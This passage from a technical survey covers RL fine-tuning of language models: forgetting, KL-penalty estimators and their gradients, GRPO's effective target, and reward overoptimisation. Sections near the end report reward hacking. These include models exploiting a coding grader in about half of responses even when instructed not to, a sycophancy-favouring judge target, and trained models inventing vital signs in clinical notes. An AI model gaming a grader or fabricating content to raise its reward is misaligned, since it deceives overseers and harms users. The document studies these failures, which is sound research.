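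These results weaken the case for on-policy sampling but don't refute it. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried many settings, although their supervised language-model runs never used a learning rate below 10⁻⁵. Two other comparisons, in which both methods used a similar source of feedback, favour on-policy training. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), an on-policy student trained on safety kept about four points more accuracy on medical questions than an off-policy student of the same teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models trained with on-policy self-distillation learned more and forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers. The length of pre-training is another possible factor besides the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026)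 discusses evidence that longer pre-training makes a model more prone to forgetting during later fine-tuning.

### On-policy runs that forget

If on-policy sampling were enough to prevent forgetting, the choice of teacher would matter little. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, tested this by training Qwen base models on mathematics with supervised fine-tuning and with RL, then using each trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of its own base model. Averaging their results for four models gives these changes in percentage points:

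| Method | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +9.6 | −2.8 |
| On-policy student of the supervised model | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| On-policy student of the RL model | +9.3 | +0.5 |
| RL | +8.9 | +0.7 |

Switching from training on the dataset to on-policy distillation from the supervised model reduced the average loss by only half a point, and the students learned about half as much mathematics. Replacing the supervised teacher with the RL teacher made a difference of almost three points. For Qwen3-8B, the student of the supervised model forgot more than its teacher, losing 4.1 points compared with 2.8. This evidence that the teacher matters is much stronger than nrehiew's evidence that it doesn't, which comes from a single pair of students.

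*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also emphasises the teacher. In its theoretical model, RL strengthens every valid strategy the base model has, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the demonstrated ones. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, which is consistent with a more distant target causing more forgetting. But the two students differed in more than their distance from the teacher, since the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen student had not.

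Distance from the base model on the training task doesn't fully explain forgetting, however. When Xu and colleagues distilled the larger Qwen3-14B base model into Qwen3-8B, the student's predictions on mathematics changed less than a sixth as much as they did under RL. Yet the student lost about a point on other tasks, while the RL model gained slightly. The student's predictions on those other tasks had changed more than twice as much as the RL model's. Across their experiments, change on other tasks predicted forgetting more consistently, but it is less useful as a predictor because measuring it requires knowing in advance which abilities to check.

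### Is the source of the samples a separate cause?

Much of the benefit of on-policy sampling comes from the target it leads to. A new task usually has many good solutions, and a dataset can demonstrate one that is far from anything the model would have written, while RL strengthens the parts of the model's existing behaviour that work. This is a difference between targets, which the divergence description handles well. It also explains why supervised fine-tuning can cause so little forgetting when its data are filtered samples from the model itself or samples from a model trained with RL.

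With a fixed teacher, the source of the text determines which prefixes count most. The choice between forward and reverse KL over whole responses already includes this weighting, so Nie's distribution of states fits within the divergence view. It does make the weighting explicit, which a comparison of token-level losses would miss.

The opening example needs a further explanation, because its two methods had almost the same target. One likely cause of the forgetting is that fine-tuning reused a fixed set of answers. Chen and colleagues found that drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting. They also used a high learning rate for this model, 10⁻⁴. In similar runs, a lower rate reduced forgetting but also reduced learning.

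On-policy training may also be safe at higher learning rates, because its updates can be less noisy near the target, as in distillation. That would fit the wider range of safe settings that Joshi and colleagues found. On-policy sampling would then be a separate cause of retention, but it would act through the size and noise of the updates, which developers can also control in other ways.

Divergence on the new task's prompts doesn't determine what happens to old abilities, whichever divergence is used, because it has no term for old prompts. A developer can add one by including general prompts in training, with the base model as the target for those prompts. The divergence then includes forgetting, so training can reduce it directly, at least for the kinds of prompts the developer included.

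## Do the algorithms in use minimise the divergence they are said to minimise?

The derivations so far use exact averages over all possible responses. Training code samples only a few responses per prompt, so it must estimate the KL penalty and compute a gradient from that estimate. In some popular implementations, the result is the gradient of a different penalty from the one in the formula, so the model is trained toward a different target.

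### Three estimators of the KL penalty

For a response y sampled from the model, let u = π_0(y)/π_θ(y). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three single-sample estimators of KL(π_θ || π_0):

k1 = −ln u, k2 = (ln u)²/2, k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. But k1 is noisy, because it is negative for every response to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because Σ π_θ · (π_0/π_θ) = Σ π_0 = 1, so k3 also has the right average. k3 is never negative, since ln u is at most u − 1. k2 is never negative either, but its average is slightly wrong.

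In the running example, the base model is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. For a model that has reached the tilted distribution with β = 1, the estimators are:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | |
| u | 2.79 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 1 |
| k1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| k2 | 0.53 | 0.0004 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
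| k3 | 0.77 | 0.0004 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%, but it rose to 25% at a true KL of 0.5. k3 was the best choice on these tests, although *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that its variance can be infinite when the two distributions differ a lot in their tails. Schulman's post discusses how to measure a divergence, for example to monitor a training run, but not how to reduce one.

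### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

The average of an estimator k depends on the model in two ways, through the value of k for each response and through how often the model produces that response. By the product rule,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π_θ].

If a developer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and computes only the first term. If the developer instead subtracts βk from the reward, the policy gradient treats k as a constant for each response and includes only the second term.

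The gradients of the three losses follow from ∇ln u = −∇ln π_θ and ∇u = −u ∇ln π_θ:

- ∇k1 = ∇ln π_θ. This averages to zero, because probabilities sum to one, and the base model has dropped out altogether. The loss adds noise but no penalty.
- ∇k2 = −ln u ∇ln π_θ. This averages to the gradient of KL(π_θ || π_0), as intended.
- ∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇ln π_θ. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest averages to −Σ π_0 ∇ln π_θ, which is the gradient of KL(π_0 || π_θ).

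So the estimator with the wrong value has the right gradient, and the two with the right value don't. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive all three results, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same ones. (Papers name the two directions differently. Tang and Munos call KL(π_0 || π_θ) the reverse KL, while Liu, Liu and colleagues use that name for KL(π_θ || π_0), so it is safest to check the order of the arguments.)

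Inside the reward, k1 is the right choice. The second term of the product rule is then E[−ln u ∇ln π_θ], the intended gradient again. This is how PPO usually handles the penalty. With k3 in the reward, the average is

∇KL(π_θ || π_0) − ∇KL(π_0 || π_θ),

which partly rewards the model for moving away from the base model. Response 1 in the table shows why. The model already gives it less often than the base model does, so a penalty should make it more likely. Subtracting k1 does so, because k1 is negative there. But k3 is 0.77, more than twice its average, so subtracting it makes response 1 rarer still. The implied objective has no maximum, because KL(π_0 || π_θ) grows without limit as the model abandons a response that the base model gives.

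GRPO uses k3 as a loss. If we treat each response as a single choice, this gives the reversed penalty from the section on RLHF. At β = 0.1, the target for that penalty gives response 1 a probability of 2.5%, instead of 5 × 10⁻⁹ without the reversal. The choice of estimator, which appears to affect only noise, can therefore change a response's target probability by many orders of magnitude.

Tang and Munos call this a bug, but *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* treats the direction of the penalty as a design choice. Either penalty is legitimate, but a developer who picks k3 for its low variance gets the reversed penalty by accident. A developer can have both a good estimate and the intended gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between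 Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy estimator of the KL and a separate, unbiased estimator of its gradient.

Most code applies these formulas token by token, which introduces another error. Summing k2 over tokens ignores each token's effect on later ones, as on-policy distillation does. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that k2 as a loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as one action, so the loss must square the response's total log ratio. A token-level k3 loss averages over prefixes that the model wrote, so its gradient isn't the gradient of either KL over whole responses.

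### What the choice does in practice

Tang and Munos first trained a small model with 100 possible outputs. With k3 as the loss, it converged to the optimum of the reversed penalty instead of the tilted distribution. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, where using k3 as the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL from the base model. Tang and Munos suggest this is because the model stayed close to the base model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal.

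The difference was large when Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, which starts far from its teacher. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 reduced it only slightly. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster still. Thinking Machines Lab had found no benefit from including these effects, but Tang and Munos were measuring the whole-response KL, which the extra terms help to minimise.

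The k3 loss barely corrects responses that the model gives far more often than the base model does, and overcorrects those that it gives far less often. The forward-KL pseudo-reward in the earlier comparison of divergences has the same imbalance. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a strong penalty, β = 0.5, and found that k2 kept the model closer to the base model than k3 did, with less variable rewards. With k1 as the loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the k3 loss caused spikes in the gradient, the k1 loss let the model drift, and only the k2 loss was stable.

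The most extensive comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty, for a single choice | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_0) | Stable |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
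| k3 in the reward | ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_0) − ∇KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | ∇KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) | Stable |

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were 6% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so the benefit was not consistently larger outside the training domain.

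This advantage may partly reflect a weaker penalty. Shah and colleagues compared the configurations at the same β, which doesn't make them equally restrictive. Raising β lowered performance in both configurations, and on a separate code-reasoning task the run with no penalty did best. The k3 models also had a lower KL(π_0 || π_θ), although that is the quantity their loss reduces. A comparison at equal distance from the base model, like the one Tang and Munos made, would be more informative.

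Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the gradient matters. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient because it includes both terms of the product rule. Qwen trained this way outperformed the model trained with k3 only in the loss, and it had the best results of any configuration on the science questions. k3 had caused collapse when it was used only in the reward.

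### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, so the model moves away from the version that wrote them, π_old. Let w = π_θ(y)/π_old(y), and let a be the response's *advantage*, its reward relative to a baseline. The algorithms maximise the average of

min(w a, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) a),

where the clip function keeps w within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a good response stops being reinforced once its probability has risen by 20%.

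Clipping changes the updates but does not move the optimum, as long as π_old is the model at the start of the update. The clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one, and the two are equal at w = 1, so if the current model maximises the unclipped objective, it also maximises the clipped one. By contrast, capping the terms of a divergence in distillation moved the optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, accordingly leave clipping out when they work out where GRPO converges.

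This argument fails if w differs from 1 before the update begins. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the software that generates responses often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even when both use the same parameters. Clipping then removes some corrections from the start, and the resulting bias can persist at convergence.

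### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in its group but leaves the penalty as it is. This changes the target, because for large groups it is equivalent to replacing β with βσ, as Vojnovic and Yun show. With a pass-or-fail reward, σ = √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the model's pass rate, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a perfect score.

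Combined with the reversed penalty, the division means that training settles at the pass rate above A that satisfies

β(ρ − A) = √(ρ(1 − ρ)),

where A is the base model's pass rate. The result can be very far from the tilted distribution:

| Base model's pass rate | Tilted, β = 1 | GRPO, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 | GRPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 85% | 99.995% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 23% | 59% | 99.96% | 99.2% |
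| 0.1% | 0.3% | 50% | 96% | 99.0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 50% | 2.2% | 99.0% |

Under GRPO's target distribution, an answer is correct with probability at least 1/(1 + β²), however rarely the base model is correct. This minimum is 99.8% at β = 0.04, a default value in Hugging Face's training library. A real run won't reach that rate on a problem the base model solves once in a million tries, because the small groups of answers it samples would almost never include a correct one. The target keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers the same as in the base model, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards doesn't explain why correct answers become less varied.

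Correcting only the direction of the penalty doesn't restore the tilted distribution. Vojnovic and Yun find that if β is small enough, the trained model then always gives the better of two answers, despite the penalty. Removing the division as well restores the standard RLHF target. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe how PPO implementations avoid the problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising, so that the division rescales the whole objective without changing the target.

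GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards matters less without a KL penalty. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for large groups GRPO then maximises the average of arcsin √ρ over prompts, where ρ is the pass rate on a prompt, instead of the average of ρ. Since arcsin √ρ increases with ρ, a model that can solve every prompt has the same optima under either objective. The division changes the order in which the model learns the prompts and, if it can't solve them all, which ones it favours. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other rescaling, to the plain pass rate.

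### Stale samples

In large training runs, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the model may have been updated many times before it trains on a given response. Weighting each response by π_θ/π_old would correct the average gradient, but these weights vary enormously for long responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the weights from the penalty term. Without them, the formulas above don't hold for old responses. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 then doesn't estimate either KL, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that the gradient of k2 also becomes biased.

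Whether this changes the target depends partly on the baseline. Suppose the samples come from some other distribution μ, and training follows the unweighted gradient

E_{y∼μ}[(r(y) − β ln [π_θ(y)/π_0(y)] − c) ∇ln π_θ(y)],

where c is the baseline. At the tilted distribution, r − β ln(π_θ/π_0) equals β ln Z for every response. If c is also β ln Z, each term is zero and the target is unchanged, whatever μ is. With on-policy samples any other constant works just as well, because ∇ln π_θ averages to zero. With stale samples it generally doesn't, so a baseline such as the average reward pushes the model off target. In the running example, β ln Z is 1.03 and the target's average reward is 1.35, so even at the target, every sampled response would be pushed down.

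Zhang's method also fits log ratios by least squares, estimating the constant as it does so. It recovers its target from any samples that cover all possible responses, provided the model can represent that target. If the model cannot, the approximation it reaches depends on where the samples came from.

The bias from old samples should also shrink if training converges, because old and new versions of the model become nearly the same, but it can do a lot of damage before then. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, although neither has an unbiased gradient in this setting. So a penalty can stabilise training even when it doesn't define exactly the intended target.

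### Stopping early

Stopping before convergence doesn't change the target, but the final model may be far from it. An earlier section showed that with pass-or-fail rewards, a series of ideal updates moves through the tilted distributions, so stopping early has the same effect as using a larger β. With Zhang's update, which penalises distance from the model that generated the samples, this holds for any reward, because n exact on-policy updates give the tilted distribution with β/n in place of β. If the base model passes 10% of the time and each update multiplies the odds of passing by e^0.1, then after 50 updates the model passes 94% of the time and exactly matches the tilted distribution with β = 0.2.

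Ordinary gradient steps don't follow this path, because they can favour common correct answers over rare ones. A run stopped at a 94% pass rate may therefore not match the tilted distribution for any β. Early stopping limits this drift but, unlike a penalty, doesn't pull the model back toward the original mix.

Some developers instead keep the penalty but periodically replace the base model in it with the current model. Liu, Liu and colleagues credit this technique, used in the ProRL recipe for long training runs, with overcoming the loss in performance that the penalty causes. The technique does this by changing the target. If training converged exactly before each replacement, the first stage would end at π_0 exp(r/β) and the second at π_0 exp(2r/β), both renormalised. Ten stages at β = 1 would therefore reach the same distribution as one stage at β = 0.1.

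## What happens when the target itself is wrong?

A model can match its target exactly and still behave badly, because the target depends on a reward that may be wrong. Korbak and colleagues separate specifying a target from approximating it, which implies that more training can make the model's behaviour worse when the reward is wrong.

### One overrated response

Let v(y) be the true value of a response, meaning how good it really is for the developer's purpose. Suppose the reward model makes a single mistake, on a rare response:

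| | Ordinary | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model π_0 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| True value v | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 base-model responses correctly, and its correlation with true value on those responses is 0.95. The tilted distributions are:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Bad | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
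| Base model | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.231 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.437 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.305 | 0.592 | 0.103 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.393 | 0.583 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

As β falls, the average reward keeps rising, but true value peaks at about β = 0.35 and then drops below the base model's. Each row is an exact optimum, so training errors don't contribute to the drop.

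If e(y) = r(y) − v(y) is the reward model's error, then exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(e/β). The flawed target is therefore the correct target multiplied by exp(e/β) and renormalised. Halving β squares this factor. The bad response has an error of 3, which multiplies its weight by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 10¹³ at β = 0.1.

With a target like this, poor optimisation can be an advantage. Suppose β = 0.2 and training never samples the bad response. A model that matches the target's odds between the other two responses gives the good one 94% of the time, so its average true value is 0.94. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.88. With better exploration, training could reduce that divergence to zero, but the average true value would then fall to −0.19.

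*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) computes such a target for a real language model. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. Only two responses were allowed, the correct answer and the user's, so the tilted distribution could be computed directly from the model's probabilities. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time. With a reward from a judge prompted to favour agreement with the user, the target at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. Nobody trained a model toward this target, so the whole increase comes from the reward. The reward's flaw was deliberate, so the result doesn't indicate how common such flaws are.

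### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, but it defines a distribution that a developer can use directly or train another model to match. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the formula for the case where no two different responses have the same reward:

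p(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

F(y) is the probability that a base-model response scores at most r(y), and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly less. The difference F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is the probability that the highest score among n independent draws is exactly r(y).

In the example, best-of-40 gives the good response 95% of the time and the bad one 4%, for an average true value of 0.91, compared with at most about 0.49 for any tilted distribution. Best-of-n does better because it uses only the order of the rewards, so whether the bad response scores 2 or 200 makes no difference. It also can't make any response more than n times as likely as under the base model. But a large enough n causes the same failure. Best-of-1,000 gives the bad response 63% of the time, and the average true value falls to −0.26.

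The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that ties never happen, so that u = F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 for base-model responses. Best-of-n multiplies the density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the selected responses. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

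Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound for real models, because they can draw the same response twice, which counts as a tie. With two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n is small enough that repeated draws are unlikely, as is typical for long responses.

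### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, systematically measured how true value rises and then falls. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the large reward model's score.

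That score rose at first and later fell, which they call *overoptimisation*. With d for the square root of the KL from the base model, the gain followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n;
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

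The large-β approximation from the section on RLHF, applied to true value, explains the initial rise. It gives a gain of about

c · s · √(2 · KL),

where c is the correlation between reward and true value under the base model and s is the standard deviation of true value. This is the term proportional to d. But c describes typical responses, and the later fall depends on rare ones. If the reward were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, true value would never fall as reward rose. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that their reward models' errors had some other form.

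Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given KL from the base model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the three-response example, a larger β likewise moves the target back to an earlier row of the table without correcting the reward.

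*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true value. These methods have no separate reward model, but they still overoptimise because they learn an implicit reward from the same limited comparisons.

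Rewards for coding can also be wrong, if a model finds a way to pass the grader without solving the problem. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty exploited the grader in 49.8% of responses, and in 53.6% when its instructions prohibited this. A heavier penalty suppressed the exploits, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly found that a strong penalty stalled training when applied at the stage where overoptimisation begins.

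Retraining the reward model may not be enough either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied counselling and creative writing, where most responses came to contain patterns that the reward model favoured. Retraining the reward model on those patterns didn't prevent the problem, and its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Adding specific penalties as new patterns appeared worked better, but this only works on patterns already visible in the responses.

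### When a tiny KL allows an enormous reward

A KL penalty can fail much more completely if extreme rewards are not rare enough. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for such a reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

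To construct that model, choose a high threshold t, give the responses that score above it a total probability of 10/t, and scale down all the others. If typical rewards are small, this raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The KL depends on how rare the high-scoring responses were to begin with:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if it was 1/t³ | KL if it was e^(−t) |
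|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Raising the threshold drives the KL toward zero with the heavy tail, 1/t³, but leaves it near 10 with the exponential tail. If true value is not heavy-tailed, a model with a tiny KL from the base model must have nearly the same average true value as the base model. The model in the last row can therefore gain 10 or more in measured reward and almost nothing in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

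In the divergence view, a heavy-tailed reward has no target at all. The sum Z of π_0 exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so there is no tilted distribution and J has no maximum. (A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.)

The result about high reward at low KL doesn't require errors to be independent of true value. The reassuring result for light tails does. If the two are independent under the base model, exp(v/β) and exp(e/β) tilt them separately, so true value has the same distribution under the target as it would with a perfect reward. Lowering β then raises true value, without limit if true value itself has no upper limit. (This needs Z to be finite at every β, which rules out exponential tails as well as heavy ones.)

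Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except for responses with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages to zero at every level of quality. But if a developer keeps only responses above an ever higher reward, nearly all of them come from the noisy middle group, and their average true value levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues use this example but give the limit as 0. Within the noisy group, responses with higher true value are still more likely to pass.)

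Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added about 0.02 to the average reward at a KL of 13 nats, far less reward per nat than the gains in the table. They therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and true value. The theorem also shows only that a bad model exists, not that training finds it. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward, but the bounded reward in the three-response example still produced a bad target.

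### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it charges only for the logarithm of a change in probability. They propose adding a penalty based on the χ² divergence,

χ²(π || π_0) = ½ Σ π_0(y) [π(y)/π_0(y) − 1]².

With this penalty alone, the same Lagrange-multiplier argument as for the reversed KL penalty gives

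π(y) = π_0(y) · [1 + (r(y) − λ)/β],

or zero where the bracket is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The ratio to the base model now grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues keep the KL penalty as well, which stops any probability from reaching zero. If w(y) = π(y)/π_0(y), the optimum with both penalties satisfies

w(y) + ln w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β.

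Replacing ln w with w + ln w in the DPO loss, and clipping extreme values, gives a practical algorithm called χPO. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the target multiplies a response's base probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. In the three-response example:

| β | KL penalty: bad response | KL penalty: true value | Both penalties: bad response | Both penalties: true value |
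|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | −0.19 | 0.8% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | −0.99 | 1.6% | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −1.00 | 11% | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −1.00 | 99% | −0.98 |

The added penalty greatly widens the range of safe settings, but the bad response still takes over when β is small enough. The example also favours the method, because the overrated response is very rare.

The choice of χ² comes from a bound on the reward model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the new model's responses is at most

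√(Σ π_0(y) w(y)² · Σ π_0(y) e(y)²).

The second sum is the mean squared error under the base model, which comparisons of that model's responses can make small. The first is 1 + 2χ². In the example, the mean squared error is 0.009. For a model that always gives the bad response, the first sum is 1,000, so the bound is √9 = 3, which equals the error on that response. The KL of that model is only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

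Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a model trained on N comparisons between base-model responses. For any alternative model π*, with a suitable β, the trained model's average true reward is within a constant times √(C/N) of π*'s, where C = Σ π*(y)²/π_0(y). C is small if the base model often produces what π* produces. In the example, C is 10 for a model that always gives the good response and 1,000 for one that always gives the bad response. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all models that training could produce.

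The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded true reward, and that the language model can represent the new target. The constant in its bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. More importantly, the guarantee covers only errors from having too few comparisons. If people consistently prefer flattery to accuracy, the "true" reward in the theorem includes that preference, and neither more data nor a stronger χ² penalty corrects it.

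In an experiment on summarising forum posts, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. Win rates in percent:

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the standard setting in the top row, the difference is within the noise. But poor settings hurt χPO much less. This is partly because its penalty is stronger, since χPO stayed closer to the base model at the same β.

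Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached a similar proposal by a different argument. They define reward hacking as optimising a reward that correlates with true value under the base model, but lowering true value below the base model's as a result. The three-response example meets this definition at β = 0.2, despite its correlation of 0.95. They prove that a sufficiently strong χ² penalty prevents such a loss, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength as proportional to √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation. At c = 0.95 this factor is still 0.31, so even a highly correlated reward needs a non-negligible penalty. In tests that included traffic control, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF, a χ² penalty was less sensitive to its strength than a KL penalty and often led to higher true value.

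*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a χ² penalty without training by replacing best-of-n with a form of rejection sampling. The KL penalty was still the most popular choice in RLHF as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Should alignment research focus on designing targets?

Specifying a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, and some researchers conclude that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, should concentrate on the first. Algorithms for approximating a distribution have many uses, so they will probably improve anyway. Designing a good target is more specific to alignment, and developers rarely examine the target distribution before training toward it.

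If no reward is ever fully accurate, staying close to the base model will remain useful, and developers should not rely only on improving the reward and then maximising it. The base model is trained on human writing, which already reflects much of what people know and care about, so a target that starts from that model needs the reward to be accurate only on text the model might plausibly produce. The amount of protection depends on β. In the example, a base probability of 0.001 kept the bad response rare at β = 1 but not at β = 0.2.

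A more serious objection is that nobody can write down the right distribution over long, consequential behaviour, such as months of running a company. A base model, a reward and β define a target without anyone having to list its probabilities, but developers still have to find out whether that target is good. Ordinary samples from the base model can easily miss the target's errors.

For short responses, Dandapanthula and colleagues can look for the errors that the target would magnify. They choose responses for expert labelling in proportion to the highest target probability that each would have under any reward within a set distance of the current one. In the trivia experiment, they replaced the judge's score with the correct one for every labelled answer. After 256 labels chosen this way, the target was wrong 2.1% of the time, compared with more than 33% when the same number of labels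 went to base-model samples.

They also trained a model to write clinical notes, with GPT-5.6 standing in for physicians. The original judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. After another model revised the judge's criteria using eight labelled base-model notes, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the new method chose the eight notes instead, the share fell to 1.0%. This supports working on targets, at least where an expert can recognise what is wrong with a response by reading it.

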